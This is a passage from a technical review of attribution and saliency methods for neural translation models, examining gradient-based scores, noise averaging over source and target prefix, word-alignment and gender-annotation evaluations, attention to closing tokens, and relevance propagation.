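The sign of the product may be close to random. Suppose the right word has the largest score by magnitude 48.9 per cent of the time, as an AER of 51.1 roughly implies. If its sign is positive only half the time, picking the word with the highest signed score is right about 24 per cent of the time, which gives an AER of about 76, compared with the observed 77.7. The same calculation comes within 3 points of the observed AER in each of the other five directions. The calculation is rough because it treats the AER as the share of wrong picks and assumes that the size of the product and the mean absolute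 gradient rank the same words highest. Ranking source tokens by the absolute value of the product would test this explanation directly.

Rapid fluctuations in the model's output would produce random signs, as the non-linearity account implies. Layer normalisation might produce them too. This standard step in a Transformer rescales each vector to a fixed spread, which partly cancels the length of an embedding. Gradient × input measures the effect of stretching the embedding, so it can miss a word that matters through its direction. For example,

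f(e) = e₁ / ‖e‖

depends only on the direction of e. At e = (1, 1), the gradient is (0.35, −0.35), but its product with e is 0. In a real Transformer, the position vectors and the surrounding words prevent exact cancellation, and the sign of the small remainder may mean little.

Averaging the gradient over noisy inputs would restore a meaningful sign in such a model if the analyst multiplies the average by the original embedding. Noise of a fixed size obscures a longer embedding less, so lengthening a helpful word's embedding would raise the probability of its translation. SmoothGrad would then help by changing what the product measures, even if the gradient does not fluctuate rapidly. Saturation, which Ding and colleagues gave as another reason for using SmoothGrad, could also contribute. The AER figures show that local gradient × input failed on these Transformers, but not which of these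 causes was responsible.

Ding and colleagues' choice of noise settings is a smaller concern. They had no hand-aligned development data, so they tuned σ and the number of copies with the Transformer on 30 sentences of the German–English test set, and left those sentences in the reported results. This may have slightly improved the Transformer's German–English result, but it cannot explain the size of the effect, because the same settings lowered the Transformer's AER by 33 to 47 points in the other five directions.

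### What alignment cannot credit

Some of the errors may come from forcing the model to score unlikely words. With free decoding, the AER of gradient × input with SmoothGrad fell from 36.4 to 26.6 on the German–English Transformer and from 27.3 to 13.7 on the convolutional model. Ding and colleagues suggest that a model behaves less erratically on output it is confident in. They also noticed that the models translated more literally than people do, which makes the output easier to align.

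The reference links also differed. For free decoding, Ding and colleagues aligned the models' own translations automatically in both directions, treating links found in both directions as sure and the rest as possible. The free-decoding figures therefore measure agreement with an automatic aligner, not with human annotators, and some of the improvement may come from the change of reference. The entropy of the scores was only slightly lower with free decoding, which suggests that forced decoding adds little noise.

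A more basic limitation is that alignment links connect output words only to source words. Suppose a model predicts "gentlemen" almost entirely from "ladies and" in the prefix. A method that faithfully reflects what the model computes would give the prefix nearly all the attribution and every German word a score close to zero. The alignment test ignores the prefix and takes the highest German score, so tiny differences between those scores determine whether the chosen word is correct. A method that gave "Kollegen" a large score would do better on the test even though it described the model wrongly.

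Target words with no counterpart in the source, such as the "I" in "I should like to begin", raise a similar problem. The test still picks a source token for "I", and this counts as an error unless an annotator marked the link as possible.

GIZA++ had the lowest AER on German to English, but its links would be the same whichever translation model an analyst wanted to explain. A low AER is therefore not enough to show that a method describes a model.

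A low AER is still informative for gradients, because any information about German or English in the scores comes from the model. If "wir" consistently ranks first for "we", the model's output must respond to "wir" in a way that reflects the correspondence between the two words. The ranking does not show how much the prediction depended on "wir" compared with the prefix.

A high AER is harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues name three sources of error that they could not separate: the model may not have learned the right correspondence, the method may fail to recover it, or the correct alignment may be ambiguous. The first is a real possibility. Li, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation* that alignment errors are likely to lead to translation errors. If the model has learned a wrong correspondence, an attribution method that reveals it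 is working correctly, but the AER counts the result as an error.

Because of the ambiguity, Ding and colleagues advise researchers against using word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods. They recommend simpler tasks with a clear right answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

### Words that suggest a gender

Other annotations record which words influenced a person's judgement. In *What Triggers my Model?*, Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (2025) compared such annotations with saliency scores for a translation model's choice of gender. English nouns such as "reader" do not specify a person's gender, but German normally requires a choice between "Leser" and "Leserin". The study used 60 naturally occurring English sentences that do not indicate the person's gender, such as "For someone who is normally a business writer, that is very valuable."

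The annotations came from an earlier study in which 20 people read each sentence and marked any words that affected their impression of the person's gender. They often disagreed: Fleiss' kappa was 0.364, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

OPUS-MT, an open translation model, translated the sentences into German, and the researchers wrote a version of each translation with the opposite gender. They then found the first token at which the two versions differed, often an article such as "der" or "die", and used Inseq to compute contrastive saliency scores for the source words. The German text before that token, which is the same in both versions, can still influence the choice, but the study compared only the source scores with the annotations.

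The scores were L2 norms of the contrastive gradient, so they did not show which gender a word favours. Before comparing the scores with the annotations, Hackenbuchner and colleagues removed the noun for the person, the end-of-sentence marker, punctuation, and articles and demonstratives. They also added up the scores of tokens that belonged to the same word.

These steps affect what the comparison can show. The noun itself may influence the choice most, and the end-of-sentence marker was among the most salient tokens. Removing tokens that people would rarely mark is reasonable when the question is which context words matter, but it also makes the remaining scores look closer to the human annotations. Adding norms favours rare words that the tokeniser splits into several pieces, which could explain why the surname "Oreskovich" ranked high although no annotator had marked it. Hackenbuchner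 and colleagues suggest that unusual tokens may influence the model more.

No established threshold separates salient words from the rest, so Hackenbuchner and colleagues tried four rules:

- the highest-scoring 5 to 25 per cent of a sentence's words;
- the single highest-scoring word;
- every word with a normalised score above a fixed value between 0.01 and 0.10;
- the smallest set of words whose scores add up to a chosen share, from 5 to 50 per cent, of the sentence's total.

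One sentence is about a scotch maker and a consumer, and "consumer" is the ambiguous noun. The highest-scoring words were "scotch" (0.079), "maker" (0.075) and "engage" (0.052). The second rule would pick only "scotch". A fixed threshold of 0.06 would also include "maker", and the fourth rule with a share of 20 per cent would include all three.

Hackenbuchner and colleagues later revised the study for the LREC conference in May 2026, adding Spanish. The revised version defines overlap as precision, the share of the model's salient words that at least one annotator had marked. The best result for each rule, in per cent, was:

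| Rule | German, December 2025 | German, revised | Spanish, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring share of words | 81.7 | 81.7 | 87.9 |
| Single highest-scoring word | 81.7 | 81.7 | 87.9 |
| Fixed minimum score | 78.7 | 79.1 | 83.1 |
| Share of the total score | 83.3 | 81.7 | 89.7 |

The researchers picked the best thresholds on the same 60 sentences that they report, so it is reassuring that the choice of rule made little difference. Because the sample is small, the German result of 81.7 per cent for the single highest word (49 of 60 sentences) has a sampling error of about 10 percentage points either way.

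These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often words picked at random from the same sentences would match. A word counted as a match if any of the 20 annotators per sentence had marked it, so a large share of the words may have qualified. The results for longer lists suggest that they did. In the first version, when the list grew to cover half of the total score, 75 per cent of the words on it still had a mark. In the revised version, counting only words marked by at least two people lowered the best overlap to 69 per cent for German and 78 per cent for Spanish.

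The measure also ignores words that people marked but the model's list left out. The revised study counted only 72 salient words for German and 67 for Spanish, out of 1,055, so precision could be high even if the list missed most of the words people marked. Nouns and verbs made up about 61 per cent of the model's salient words in each language, while people marked proper nouns and adjectives most often. More than 40 per cent of the salient words had a direct grammatical link to the ambiguous noun, whereas people also used more distant words. Some of this difference may come from annotators marking whole phrases, which the study then split into words.

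The model's translations also often differed from the annotators' judgements of gender. OPUS-MT used the masculine in 88 per cent of the German translations and 83 per cent of the Spanish ones, but in a third of the sentences most annotators took the person to be a woman. Because the norms have no sign, a word can count as relevant to both the annotators and the model even if it didn't imply the same gender for both. For example, a word that suggested a woman to an annotator counts as a match even if the model chose the masculine and the word barely weakened that choice.

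The scores may also not be specific to gender, because Inseq's contrast adds little when the alternative word is very unlikely. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) reports a related problem in speech translation. For English to French, saliency maps based on the difference between two gender forms had a correlation of 0.93 with maps for the predicted word alone. Maps based on a relative version of the contrast had a correlation of only 0.33 with them and picked out features more specific to gender. This is less of a concern when "der" and "die" share nearly all the probability, since anything that lowers one must then raise the other. Reporting both probabilities for each sentence would show which case applies.

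### Plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Hackenbuchner and colleagues present their comparison as a test of plausibility and explicitly do not claim that their explanations are faithful. But their conclusion that similar context influences people and the model requires the explanations to be at least partly faithful. If the scores misdescribe the model, their overlap with the annotations shows only that the scoring formula and the annotators pick out similar words.

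An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and the reverse. A method that highlighted stereotypically gendered words in every sentence would look convincing, whether or not the model used them. If the model produced "der" only because masculine articles are more common in its training data, a faithful explanation would give little weight to any context word, and readers might find it unhelpful. This is a real possibility because the large majority of the translations are masculine. Normalising the scores to sum to one would hide the low weights, because some word always ranks first, even when all the original scores are tiny.

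*Explaining GAND* (Hackenbuchner, Degraeuwe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of naturally occurring gender-ambiguous sentences and applies contrastive attribution to part of it. More data would make the overlap figures more precise but would leave open whether the attributions are faithful to the model, because the annotations describe readers rather than the model.

Comparing attributions with human annotations is more informative if the researcher first checks that the context affected the prediction. Sarti (2026), in *From Insights to Impact*, describes PECoRe, a framework that does this for translation models that use surrounding text. It first uses information-theoretic measures to find output tokens that are sensitive to the context, then applies contrastive attribution to find the cues responsible. In widely used multilingual models, it traced gender agreement errors to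 pronouns that the model had linked to the wrong word. It also found that models sometimes relied too heavily on context in the target language, which source-only annotations would have missed.

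## Noise averaging extended to the target prefix

A saliency score for the source word "Kollegen" can be correct without showing whether the prefix word "ladies" mattered more to the prediction of "gentlemen". Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, noted that none of the many earlier studies had explicitly evaluated how much the source and the prefix each contribute to a prediction. Ferrando and Costa-jussà cite hallucination as an extreme case of the prefix's influence. A hallucinating model writes fluent text that is mostly unrelated to the source, so ranking the source words explains almost nothing. They therefore extended SmoothGrad from the source embeddings to the target prefix embeddings.

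### The prefix score

Write yᵢ for the embedding of prefix token i, and ‖yᵢ‖ for its length. To score the prefix for the output word at step t, the analyst leaves the source embeddings untouched and does the following:

1. Add normally distributed noise to every prefix embedding, with standard deviation σᵢ = λ‖yᵢ‖. Ferrando and Costa-jussà set λ to 1 per cent.
2. Run the model and back-propagate from the probability of the output word.
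3. Take the L2 norm of the gradient for each prefix token.
4. Repeat with fresh noise until there are N norms per token, and average them.

With ŷ⁽ⁿ⁾ for the n-th noisy copy of the prefix, the score is

ψ(yᵢ, yₜ) = (1/N) Σₙ ‖∇_{yᵢ} P(yₜ | ŷ⁽ⁿ⁾, x)‖

where the gradient is the one at the noisy embeddings. The source-side counterpart keeps the prefix clean and adds noise to the source:

ψ(xⱼ, yₜ) = (1/N) Σₙ ‖∇_{xⱼ} P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x̂⁽ⁿ⁾)‖

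Ding and colleagues got their best results with a different source score, the signed product of gradient and embedding, and they added the same amount of noise to every token.

Because σᵢ applies to each entry of the embedding separately, noise of 1 per cent across 512 entries gives a noise vector about 23 per cent as long as the embedding. This disturbance is substantial, but still much smaller than the distance between two perpendicular embeddings of that length.

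Scaling the noise to each embedding means that the noise would double if all embeddings doubled in length, which fixes a flaw in the rule that Ding and Koehn used for language models. It also introduces a mismatch, because the gradient norm measures the effect of a shift of fixed length, while the size of the noise depends on the embedding's length. Suppose token A has an embedding of length 1 and a gradient norm of 0.3, and token B has an embedding of length 3 and a gradient norm of 0.2. A scores higher, but moving each embedding by 1 per cent of its length can change the probability by up to 0.003 for A and 0.006 for B. Multiplying each gradient norm by the embedding's length, ‖yᵢ‖, would put the score on the same scale as the noise.

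ψ also takes the norm of each gradient before averaging, so opposite gradients do not cancel. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) uses the same order for text classifiers, whereas the text version of Smilkov and colleagues' method usually averages the gradient vectors first. With the norm first, ψ cannot show whether "ladies" made "gentlemen" more or less likely.

Since the Taylor argument in the same paper does not justify a norm, the score has to rest on its meaning as average sensitivity.

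### Routes from the prefix to the prediction

A prefix token can influence the next word in several ways, and Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, write out the two most direct ones. Let uⱼ be the vector that enters a decoder layer at prefix position j, with t − 1 the latest position. The self-attention block computes

ũ = LN(Σⱼ F(uⱼ) + b + uₜ₋₁)

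Here F(uⱼ) is the vector from position j after the attention weights and linear maps, b is a constant vector, and LN is layer normalisation. Every prefix token contributes through the sum. The latest token also contributes through the last term, the residual connection, which carries its vector past the attention mechanism. Cross-attention then adds the source, with eⱼ for the encoder outputs:

LN(Σⱼ F′(eⱼ) + b′ + ũ)

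The prefix information in ũ again goes through unweighted, whatever the attention to the source.

With six stacked layers, words can also affect the prediction through indirect routes. The position of "and" can receive information from "ladies" in a low layer and pass it on in a higher one. The prefix also determines the query in cross-attention, so it affects which source words the decoder attends to. Source words can also reach the prediction through earlier prefix positions, which have their own cross-attention. The gradient for an embedding sums the effects of all routes that start there. Information from "Kollegen" that passes through the position of "and" therefore counts toward the gradient for "Kollegen", not the gradient for "and".

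The residual connection gives the latest token an extra route to the prediction, which may raise its score regardless of its meaning. The Dutch example from Inseq is consistent with this, since the latest token has the highest prefix score in all three rows with more than one prefix token. In the row for the pronoun "zijn", that token is "verliest" ("loses"). Yin and Neubig saw a similar preference for the last token in GPT-2. An analyst could check for this effect by averaging the scores at each distance from the prediction and looking for tokens that exceed the average for their position.

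### Four tokens of one sentence

Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained a six-layer German–English Transformer on 1.9 million sentence pairs from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. They then applied the prefix score to the reference translation of the sentence about Mr Burtone, with these results:

| Output token | Prefix token with a high score | Position of that prefix token |
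|---|---|---|
| gentlemen | ladies | two tokens back |
| by | begin | latest |
| t (second piece of "Burtone") | bur (first piece) | latest |
| for | thanking | several tokens back |

All four pairs make sense. "Ladies and" predicts "gentlemen", "thanking" predicts "for", and the second piece of a name depends on the first. But the study gives prefix saliencies only for these four tokens, all from one sentence, and doesn't check them against annotations or another test set.

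Two of the four examples are also weak evidence, because the high-scoring token is the most recent one and the residual connection alone might explain its score. The "Ladies" and "thanking" examples are more convincing because nearer tokens scored lower. Ferrando and Costa-jussà do not report plain gradient norms for the same tokens, so the examples do not show whether the noise made any difference. It may have, since noise greatly improved the source-side alignments that Ding and colleagues drew from a Transformer's gradient magnitudes.

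Ferrando and colleagues found almost the same dependence of "for" on a word of thanks using a different model and a method without gradients, which lends some support to the earlier result. Their method, ALTI+, measures how much each input vector contributes to a layer's output, then multiplies these contributions along every path through the model. They ran it on M2M-100, the multilingual model of the Dutch example, for a Spanish sentence translated into English. "For" relied on "thanks", "Williams" on "Mr" and "into" on "introducing". This too is a single example, and ALTI+ stops before the final softmax, so it cannot explain why the model preferred one candidate word to another.

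### Attention that skips the source

The four tokens matter to Ferrando and Costa-jussà because the decoder, while predicting each of them, directs much of its cross-attention to the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop of the German sentence. This is wrong as an alignment, since "gentlemen" does not translate a full stop. Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that the model avoids taking in source information this way.

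Cross-attention forms its output z from the value vectors. In the trained model, the value vector of the end-of-sentence token has a length of almost zero in every head. If that token receives a weight of 0.9, the other source tokens share the remaining 0.1, so z is short. The layer then adds z to the decoder's existing vector, which barely changes. The outputs of cross-attention were indeed short for "and" and "gentlemen". Clark and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that BERT, an encoder-only model, uses a separator token for the same purpose, to leave the existing vector nearly unchanged.

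Five models trained from different random seeds showed the same pattern, except that one used the final punctuation mark instead of the end-of-sentence token. This suggests that the role matters regardless of which token fills it. Across the test set, the encoder's output vectors for these two tokens also had consistently negative cosine similarity with those for other tokens.

Further test-set figures come from the 508 hand-aligned sentence pairs. Ferrando and Costa-jussà averaged the heads of the best layer and aligned each output word to the source token with the most attention. Links to closing tokens made up 60.6 per cent of the errors. The share of words that gave closing tokens more than half of their attention varied by part of speech:

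| Part of speech | Share in per cent |
|---|---|
| Adpositions (such as "by" and "for") | 49.1 |
| Particles | 33.9 |
| Nouns | 24.0 |
| Verbs | 12.4 |
| Determiners | 9.4 |
| Numerals | 6.8 |
| Auxiliaries | 4.5 |

The ordering fits the account, because adpositions can often be predicted from the words before them, while a number has to come from the source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà say that these results demonstrate a correlation between attention to closing tokens and a lack of source contribution. The table alone cannot demonstrate this correlation, because it measures only attention. It is reasonable to assume that adpositions take little from the source, and the study illustrates this assumption with the example sentence.

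They also tried to recover better alignments in two ways. One sets the attention to closing tokens to zero, so that the source word with the next-highest weight wins. The other replaces the plain average over heads with a weighted one. A head's weight is the sum of the gradient norms for its value vectors, divided by the total over all heads. The alignment error rates (AER) in per cent were:

| Method | Attention while predicting the word | Attention with the word as decoder input |
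|---|---|---|
| Plain average of heads | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Weighted heads | 47.6 | 27.1 |
| Closing tokens masked | 39.3 | 23.5 |
| Both | 38.5 | 22.1 |

The right-hand column shows results for attention taken one step later, after the decoder has received the reference word as its latest input. Those alignments are better, but they show which source word resembles a word already in the prefix and reveal little about why the model predicted it. In the prediction column, the combined methods lower the AER from 47.7 to 38.5, and masking accounts for 8.4 of the 9.2 points.

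The fall shows that when the model puts most of its attention on a closing token, whose value vector is close to zero, it still tends to give the corresponding source word more weight than the remaining tokens. The fall does not test the prefix saliencies, which are not used in the calculation.

Ferrando and colleagues later reached nearly the same AER without a mask. They measured how much each source token contributed to the output of the cross-attention block, taking the value vectors into account. By this measure, the end-of-sentence token contributed almost nothing, and the AER in the fifth layer was 38.8 per cent, again compared with 47.7 for attention weights.

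They also measured how attention to the end-of-sentence token relates to the contribution of the residual connection, which is missing from the part-of-speech table. Across 1,000 test sentences, the two correlated strongly in almost every layer, and most strongly in the last ones. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because attention weights sum to one and more weight on an empty value vector leaves less for the rest of the source. The result confirms that the mechanism operates throughout the test set, which a single sentence could not show.

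However, it concerns only one layer at a time. A decoder vector that takes little from the source in layer five may already contain plenty of source information from layers one to four, which the residual connection carries forward together with the prefix. Heavy attention to the end-of-sentence token therefore means that a layer adds little from the source, but the prediction as a whole may still depend on the source.

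### Noise on the prefix, the source or both

Keeping the source clean has a drawback in the case that "gentlemen" was meant to illustrate. In the toy model where either input suffices, f = s + p − sp, the derivative with respect to the prefix feature p is 1 − s. Noise on the prefix cannot change it, so with a clean source (s = 1) the prefix score is exactly 0 however many copies the analyst draws. Noise on the source as well raises the score to about 0.8σ. The source feature behaves the same way with the roles exchanged:

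| Noise on | Score for s | Score for p |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Prefix only | 0.8σ | 0 |
| Source only | 0 | 0.8σ |
| Both | 0.8σ | 0.8σ |

Adding noise to one input reveals the influence of the other. Computing prefix scores with a noisy prefix and source scores with a noisy source gives 0 for both, the same as with no noise. The order of operations also matters, because averaging the gradient vectors before taking the norm would give an expected score of 0 in every row.

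The trained model gave "ladies" a high score with a clean source, so it evidently does not behave exactly like the toy model. Its output probability is a nonlinear function of the prefix embeddings, and the German may not have been enough to make "gentlemen" certain. Prefix noise can also reveal redundancy within the prefix. If either of two prefix tokens is sufficient, then f = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, the derivative with respect to p₁ is 1 − p₂, and noise on p₂ gives p₁ a score of about 0.8σ. Prefix noise misses redundancy between the prefix and the source, which is common in translation because the next word is often both predictable from the preceding English and a direct translation of a source word.

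When both features are necessary (f = sp), it hardly matters where the noise is added. The derivative with respect to p is s, which is 1 when the source is clean and averages 1 when it is noisy.

Adding noise to the source and target prefix together takes N backward passes per output word to compute both sets of scores, while adding it to each separately takes 2N. Joint noise also has the advantage that both sets of scores describe the model at the same inputs. However, it makes more tokens noisy at once, so the model's prediction is more likely to change.

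An analyst who wants to rank the prefix tokens given this exact German sentence has good reason to leave the source free of noise. Adding noise to both inputs is safer for finding out whether the prefix had any influence at all, because a zero attribution is then stronger evidence that it had none.

There is little direct evidence on which version works better. The closest comparison comes from speech. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) masked parts of a model's two inputs, the audio and the earlier output tokens. In preliminary experiments, masking them separately gave more accurate saliency maps than masking them together. In the either-suffices toy model, masking one input at a time would miss the influence of both. If such cases were common in speech, separate masking should have done worse, unless the extra disruption from joint masking reduced accuracy even more. These experiments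 did not use gradients, so they are only weak evidence about noise.

### Prefix scores in Inseq

Inseq, the toolkit of Sarti and colleagues, computes prefix scores for encoder-decoder models when its attribute_target setting is on. Sarti and colleagues recommend including the prefix in most cases, and scoring the source alone for purposes such as deriving word alignments. However, Inseq's *Attribution Methods* page documents that the setting is off by default, so users get only source scores unless they turn it on.

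In their example, Flan-T5 (an encoder-decoder model) answers "yes" to the question "Does 3 + 3 equal 6?" and then predicts the end marker. This second prediction draws on the "yes" in the prefix, which an attribution map of the source alone could not have shown.

Leaving out the prefix also inflates the normalized source scores. By default, Inseq takes the L2 norm of each token's gradient, then rescales the scores for each output token so that source and prefix together sum to one. Suppose two source tokens have gradient norms of 0.01 and 0.03 and one prefix token has 0.36. With the prefix included, the scores are 0.025, 0.075 and 0.9. Without it, the two source tokens get 0.25 and 0.75, so the second appears to dominate the prediction, although the prediction barely responds to it.

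Ferrando and colleagues point out that gradient scores for the prefix do not quantify the relative contributions of the source and the prefix, even though the scores look like shares of a total. One reason is that gradients depend on the lengths of the embeddings. Doubling the length of a model's decoder embeddings and halving the weights applied to them would leave the model's function unchanged but halve the length of every prefix gradient.

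For some methods, the setting changes the scores even before the rescaling. Depending on the setting, the Inseq code either adds the prefix embeddings, with a baseline, to the inputs under study or passes them to the model as fixed values. Plain gradients for the source are the same in both cases. With Integrated Gradients, the source feature's score in the either-suffices toy model is 0.5 if the prefix starts from its baseline and 0 if it keeps its real embeddings throughout. Two studies that both report "Integrated Gradients for the source" may therefore have measured different things.

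In the Dutch example, Sarti and colleagues replaced "leraar", the masculine noun that came before the wrong pronoun, with the gender-neutral "leerkracht" and compared the attributions for the correct pronoun, "haar". The neutral noun raised the probability of "haar" by 0.20. The noun's share of the attribution rose by 0.18, while that of the English "her" fell by 0.10. The change in probability is the stronger finding because it comes from changing the word and rerunning the model. It indicates that "leraar" contributed to the error, as its prefix score of 0.13 had suggested.

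For each output token in the published Dutch example, the displayed source and prefix scores sum to between 0.57 and 0.86. If Sarti and colleagues used the default rescaling, the missing 14 to 43 per cent went to tokens that the table omits, probably sentence markers and language codes. Those tokens are also worth displaying because of the end-of-sentence token's role in cross-attention.

Inseq does not offer Ferrando and Costa-jussà's formula. Its closest gradient method is GradientSHAP, from the general attribution library Captum. GradientSHAP adds noise to each input, picks a random point between the noisy input and a randomly chosen baseline, and multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between input and baseline. It averages the results over noisy copies before Inseq takes any norm, so values with opposite signs can cancel.

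By default, Captum sets the standard deviation of the noise to 0 and the number of samples to 5, so a user who changes nothing gets no noise. The user can set different amounts of noise for the source and the prefix, which would allow a comparison of the four rows in the table above. Scaling the noise to each token's embedding would need additional code.

### Speech and summarisation

Later work on speech also scored both inputs but used repeated masking instead of gradients. Fucci and colleagues describe their method, SPES, as the first to explain each token from an autoregressive speech-to-text model using both the audio and the earlier output. An earlier method for such models had treated the prediction steps as independent and so ignored the prefix. Fucci and colleagues avoid gradients because they can be unstable and sensitive to noise, and accept the extra computation that masking requires.

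To score the prefix, SPES replaces the embeddings of randomly selected earlier tokens with zeros and leaves the audio intact. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output distributions before and after the replacement. A token's score is the average divergence over all the runs in which its embedding was zero. Other tokens are usually zero in the same runs, so the score can reflect redundancy within the prefix, much as adding noise to several tokens does. Like Fisher Scope, the score cannot explain the choice of one word over another, because the divergence covers the whole vocabulary.

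SPES then standardises the audio map and the prefix map separately, giving each a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, before rescaling both together to the range from 0 to 1. Fucci and colleagues intend the result to reflect the relative importance of the two inputs, but the separate standardisation removes any difference in the overall size of their scores. For example, prefix scores of 1, 2 and 3 and audio scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become identical. The maps can therefore rank tokens within the prefix and regions within the audio, but they are a poor guide to which input mattered more.

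*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) uses SPES to attribute each output token to regions of the audio, and calls it the state-of-the-art method for this kind of model.

*Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (Xu and Durrett, 2021) measures the influence of the prefix in summarisation without computing saliency for it. It compares the predictions of BART, an encoder-decoder model, with those of two versions that see only the summary so far: the original language model, and the summarisation model with no document. The difference between two output distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which ranges from 0 to 2.

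On XSum, a dataset of short news summaries, both prefix-only versions came within 0.5 of the full model for 17.6 per cent of tokens, such as "Khan" after "Sadiq". Another 69.6 per cent, such as "Cameron" after "David", needed the document. For these tokens, Xu and Durrett then attributed the prediction to words in the document, using gradients, Integrated Gradients and other methods. Classifying tokens first avoids ranking source words for predictions that hardly use the source.

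Their figures also allow a rough comparison with the attention results in translation. Adpositions made up 28.6 per cent of the tokens that the prefix alone could predict but 13.9 per cent of all tokens, which implies that the prefix alone could predict about 36 per cent of adpositions, twice the overall rate. In translation, 49.1 per cent of adpositions gave most of their attention to closing tokens. The difference is larger for determiners, of which at least 27 per cent were predictable from the prefix in summaries but only 9.4 per cent skipped the source in translation, perhaps because there is usually a German article to translate.

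Removing the document is a narrower test than computing a saliency score. Xu and Durrett say that a partial input that nearly reproduces the full model's distribution is sufficient to explain the prediction, but perhaps not necessary. In the either-suffices toy model, removing the source leaves the output at 1, so the test correctly shows that the prefix is enough, but the result would be the same if the model had ignored the source altogether.

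## Measuring the balance between source and target prefix

An analyst can add up the scores of the source tokens and of the prefix tokens, then report each total as a share, such as 70 per cent source and 30 per cent prefix. When the scores come from gradients, these shares are hard to interpret for several reasons.

The totals depend on the number of tokens as well as the scale of the embeddings. Suppose every source and prefix token has a gradient norm of 0.1, and the source has 20 tokens. The prefix accounts for about 5 per cent of the total when it contains one token and 50 per cent when it contains 20, although no token has become more influential. Averaging within each group avoids this growth, but then one decisive word among 19 irrelevant ones has little effect on its group's average.

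Norms do not add up to any fixed quantity, so a total has no meaning by itself. The sum of gradient × input scores approximates the change in output from a zero baseline. However, these scores can cancel, so a source total near zero may come from two large scores with opposite signs.

A separate problem is that in free decoding the prefix itself depends on the source. A model that has written "ladies and" generated those words from the German, so the German influences "gentlemen" both directly and through the prefix. A gradient computed with the prefix held fixed omits the second route. Back-propagation can't recover it because the decoder makes a discrete choice of words. A tiny change to the German embeddings normally leaves "ladies" in place, so the derivative along this route is zero. In forced decoding this route does not exist, since the analyst supplies the prefix.

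### The variance of the output probability

Ferrando and Costa-jussà compare the two inputs by how much noise on each one disturbs the prediction. They add noise to all the source embeddings, leave the prefix clean, and record the probability of the output word for N noisy copies. The source contribution is the variance of these probabilities:

C_S = (1/N) Σₙ (P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x̂⁽ⁿ⁾) − P̄)²

Here x̂⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th noisy source and P̄ is the mean probability. The prefix contribution, C_T, uses a noisy prefix and a clean source. The noise in each entry has a standard deviation of λ = 1 per cent of the embedding's length, as with the prefix saliencies.

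The measure needs no back-propagation, but it is not an independent check on gradients. Write gⱼ for the gradient with respect to source token j and εⱼ for the noise on it. For small noise,

P(x̂) ≈ P(x) + Σⱼ gⱼ · εⱼ

The noise entries are independent, so their variances add:

C_S ≈ λ² Σⱼ ‖xⱼ‖² ‖gⱼ‖²

One backward pass would give almost the same number. When C_T and the prefix saliencies both point to the prefix for "gentlemen", they provide largely the same information.

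The formula corrects for the scale of the embeddings, since doubling them while halving the gradients leaves each product unchanged. When the noise is small, the ratio of C_S to C_T is also the same for the probability and the log-probability, because the factor by which their gradients differ cancels.

The measure is still biased towards the longer sequence because it sums over tokens. The source's share also depends on the unit. Suppose two source tokens have embeddings of length 1 and gradient norms of 0.2 and 0.1, while a single prefix token has an embedding of length 2 and a gradient norm of 0.1. Then C_S is 0.05λ² and C_T is 0.04λ². The source's share is 56 per cent when calculated from these variances, 53 per cent from their square roots, the standard deviations, and 75 per cent from the summed gradient norms.

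Keeping one input clean also hides redundancy, as it does for gradients. In the either-suffices toy model, both contributions are zero.

Noise of 1 per cent may not be small enough for the linear formula, because the whole noise vector is about 23 per cent as long as a 512-entry embedding, and curvature in thousands of directions can add up. Doubling λ would increase the linear part of the variance fourfold and the part due to second derivatives sixteenfold, which would show which part dominates.

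In the sentence about Mr Burtone, the measure's results match intuition. The first piece of "Burtone" depended almost entirely on the source, and the later pieces still relied heavily on it, while "by" depended mainly on the prefix. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also report that the length of the cross-attention output rose and fell with these contributions. This supports the measure better than agreement with the saliencies does, because that length does not come from a gradient, but the evidence is from only one sentence.

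### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) fixes the total in advance and then divides it. Bach and colleagues introduced the method for images in 2015, and Voita and colleagues extended it to translation with a Transformer. They start from the logit of the model's most probable word and treat it as a total relevance of 1. Moving backwards through the network, each neuron j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the neurons i that feed into it:

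Rᵢ←ⱼ = vᵢⱼRⱼ, with Σᵢ vᵢⱼ = 1

Because the fractions add up to one at every neuron, no relevance appears or disappears. At each decoder layer, some relevance passes through cross-attention into the encoder and reaches the source embeddings. The rest reaches the prefix embeddings. The source and prefix shares therefore sum to one at every step.

The fractions depend on the rule used to divide relevance. When a neuron sums weighted inputs, Voita and colleagues divide its relevance among the positive ones in proportion to their size. Inputs of 3, 1 and −2 would receive 75, 25 and 0 per cent, so evidence against a word receives no share. A more general version, the αβ-rule, can also give weight to negative inputs. Voita and colleagues tried weighting both kinds equally but rejected that setting because the patterns in the heatmaps did not seem reasonable, so their choice rests on plausibility.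 Their formula also counts a positive bias term among the inputs, so the tokens' scores may need rescaling before they sum to one.

Softmax, layer normalisation and residual connections do not fit this rule directly. For an operation f with n inputs, Voita and colleagues use a first-order Taylor approximation around zero to define each input's contribution:

zᵢ = f(0)/n + (∂f/∂xᵢ)xᵢ

This is gradient × input again, with the baseline output split equally among the inputs. It is applied to one operation at a time instead of the whole model, but it still omits the remainder. For a residual connection, which only adds two vectors, the remainder is zero. For layer normalisation, the approximation is very poor, because the gradient × input terms nearly cancel however large the output is. The propagation rule then drops the negative terms and rescales the positive ones. The rules force the shares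 to sum to one, so that sum is not evidence that the division is accurate.

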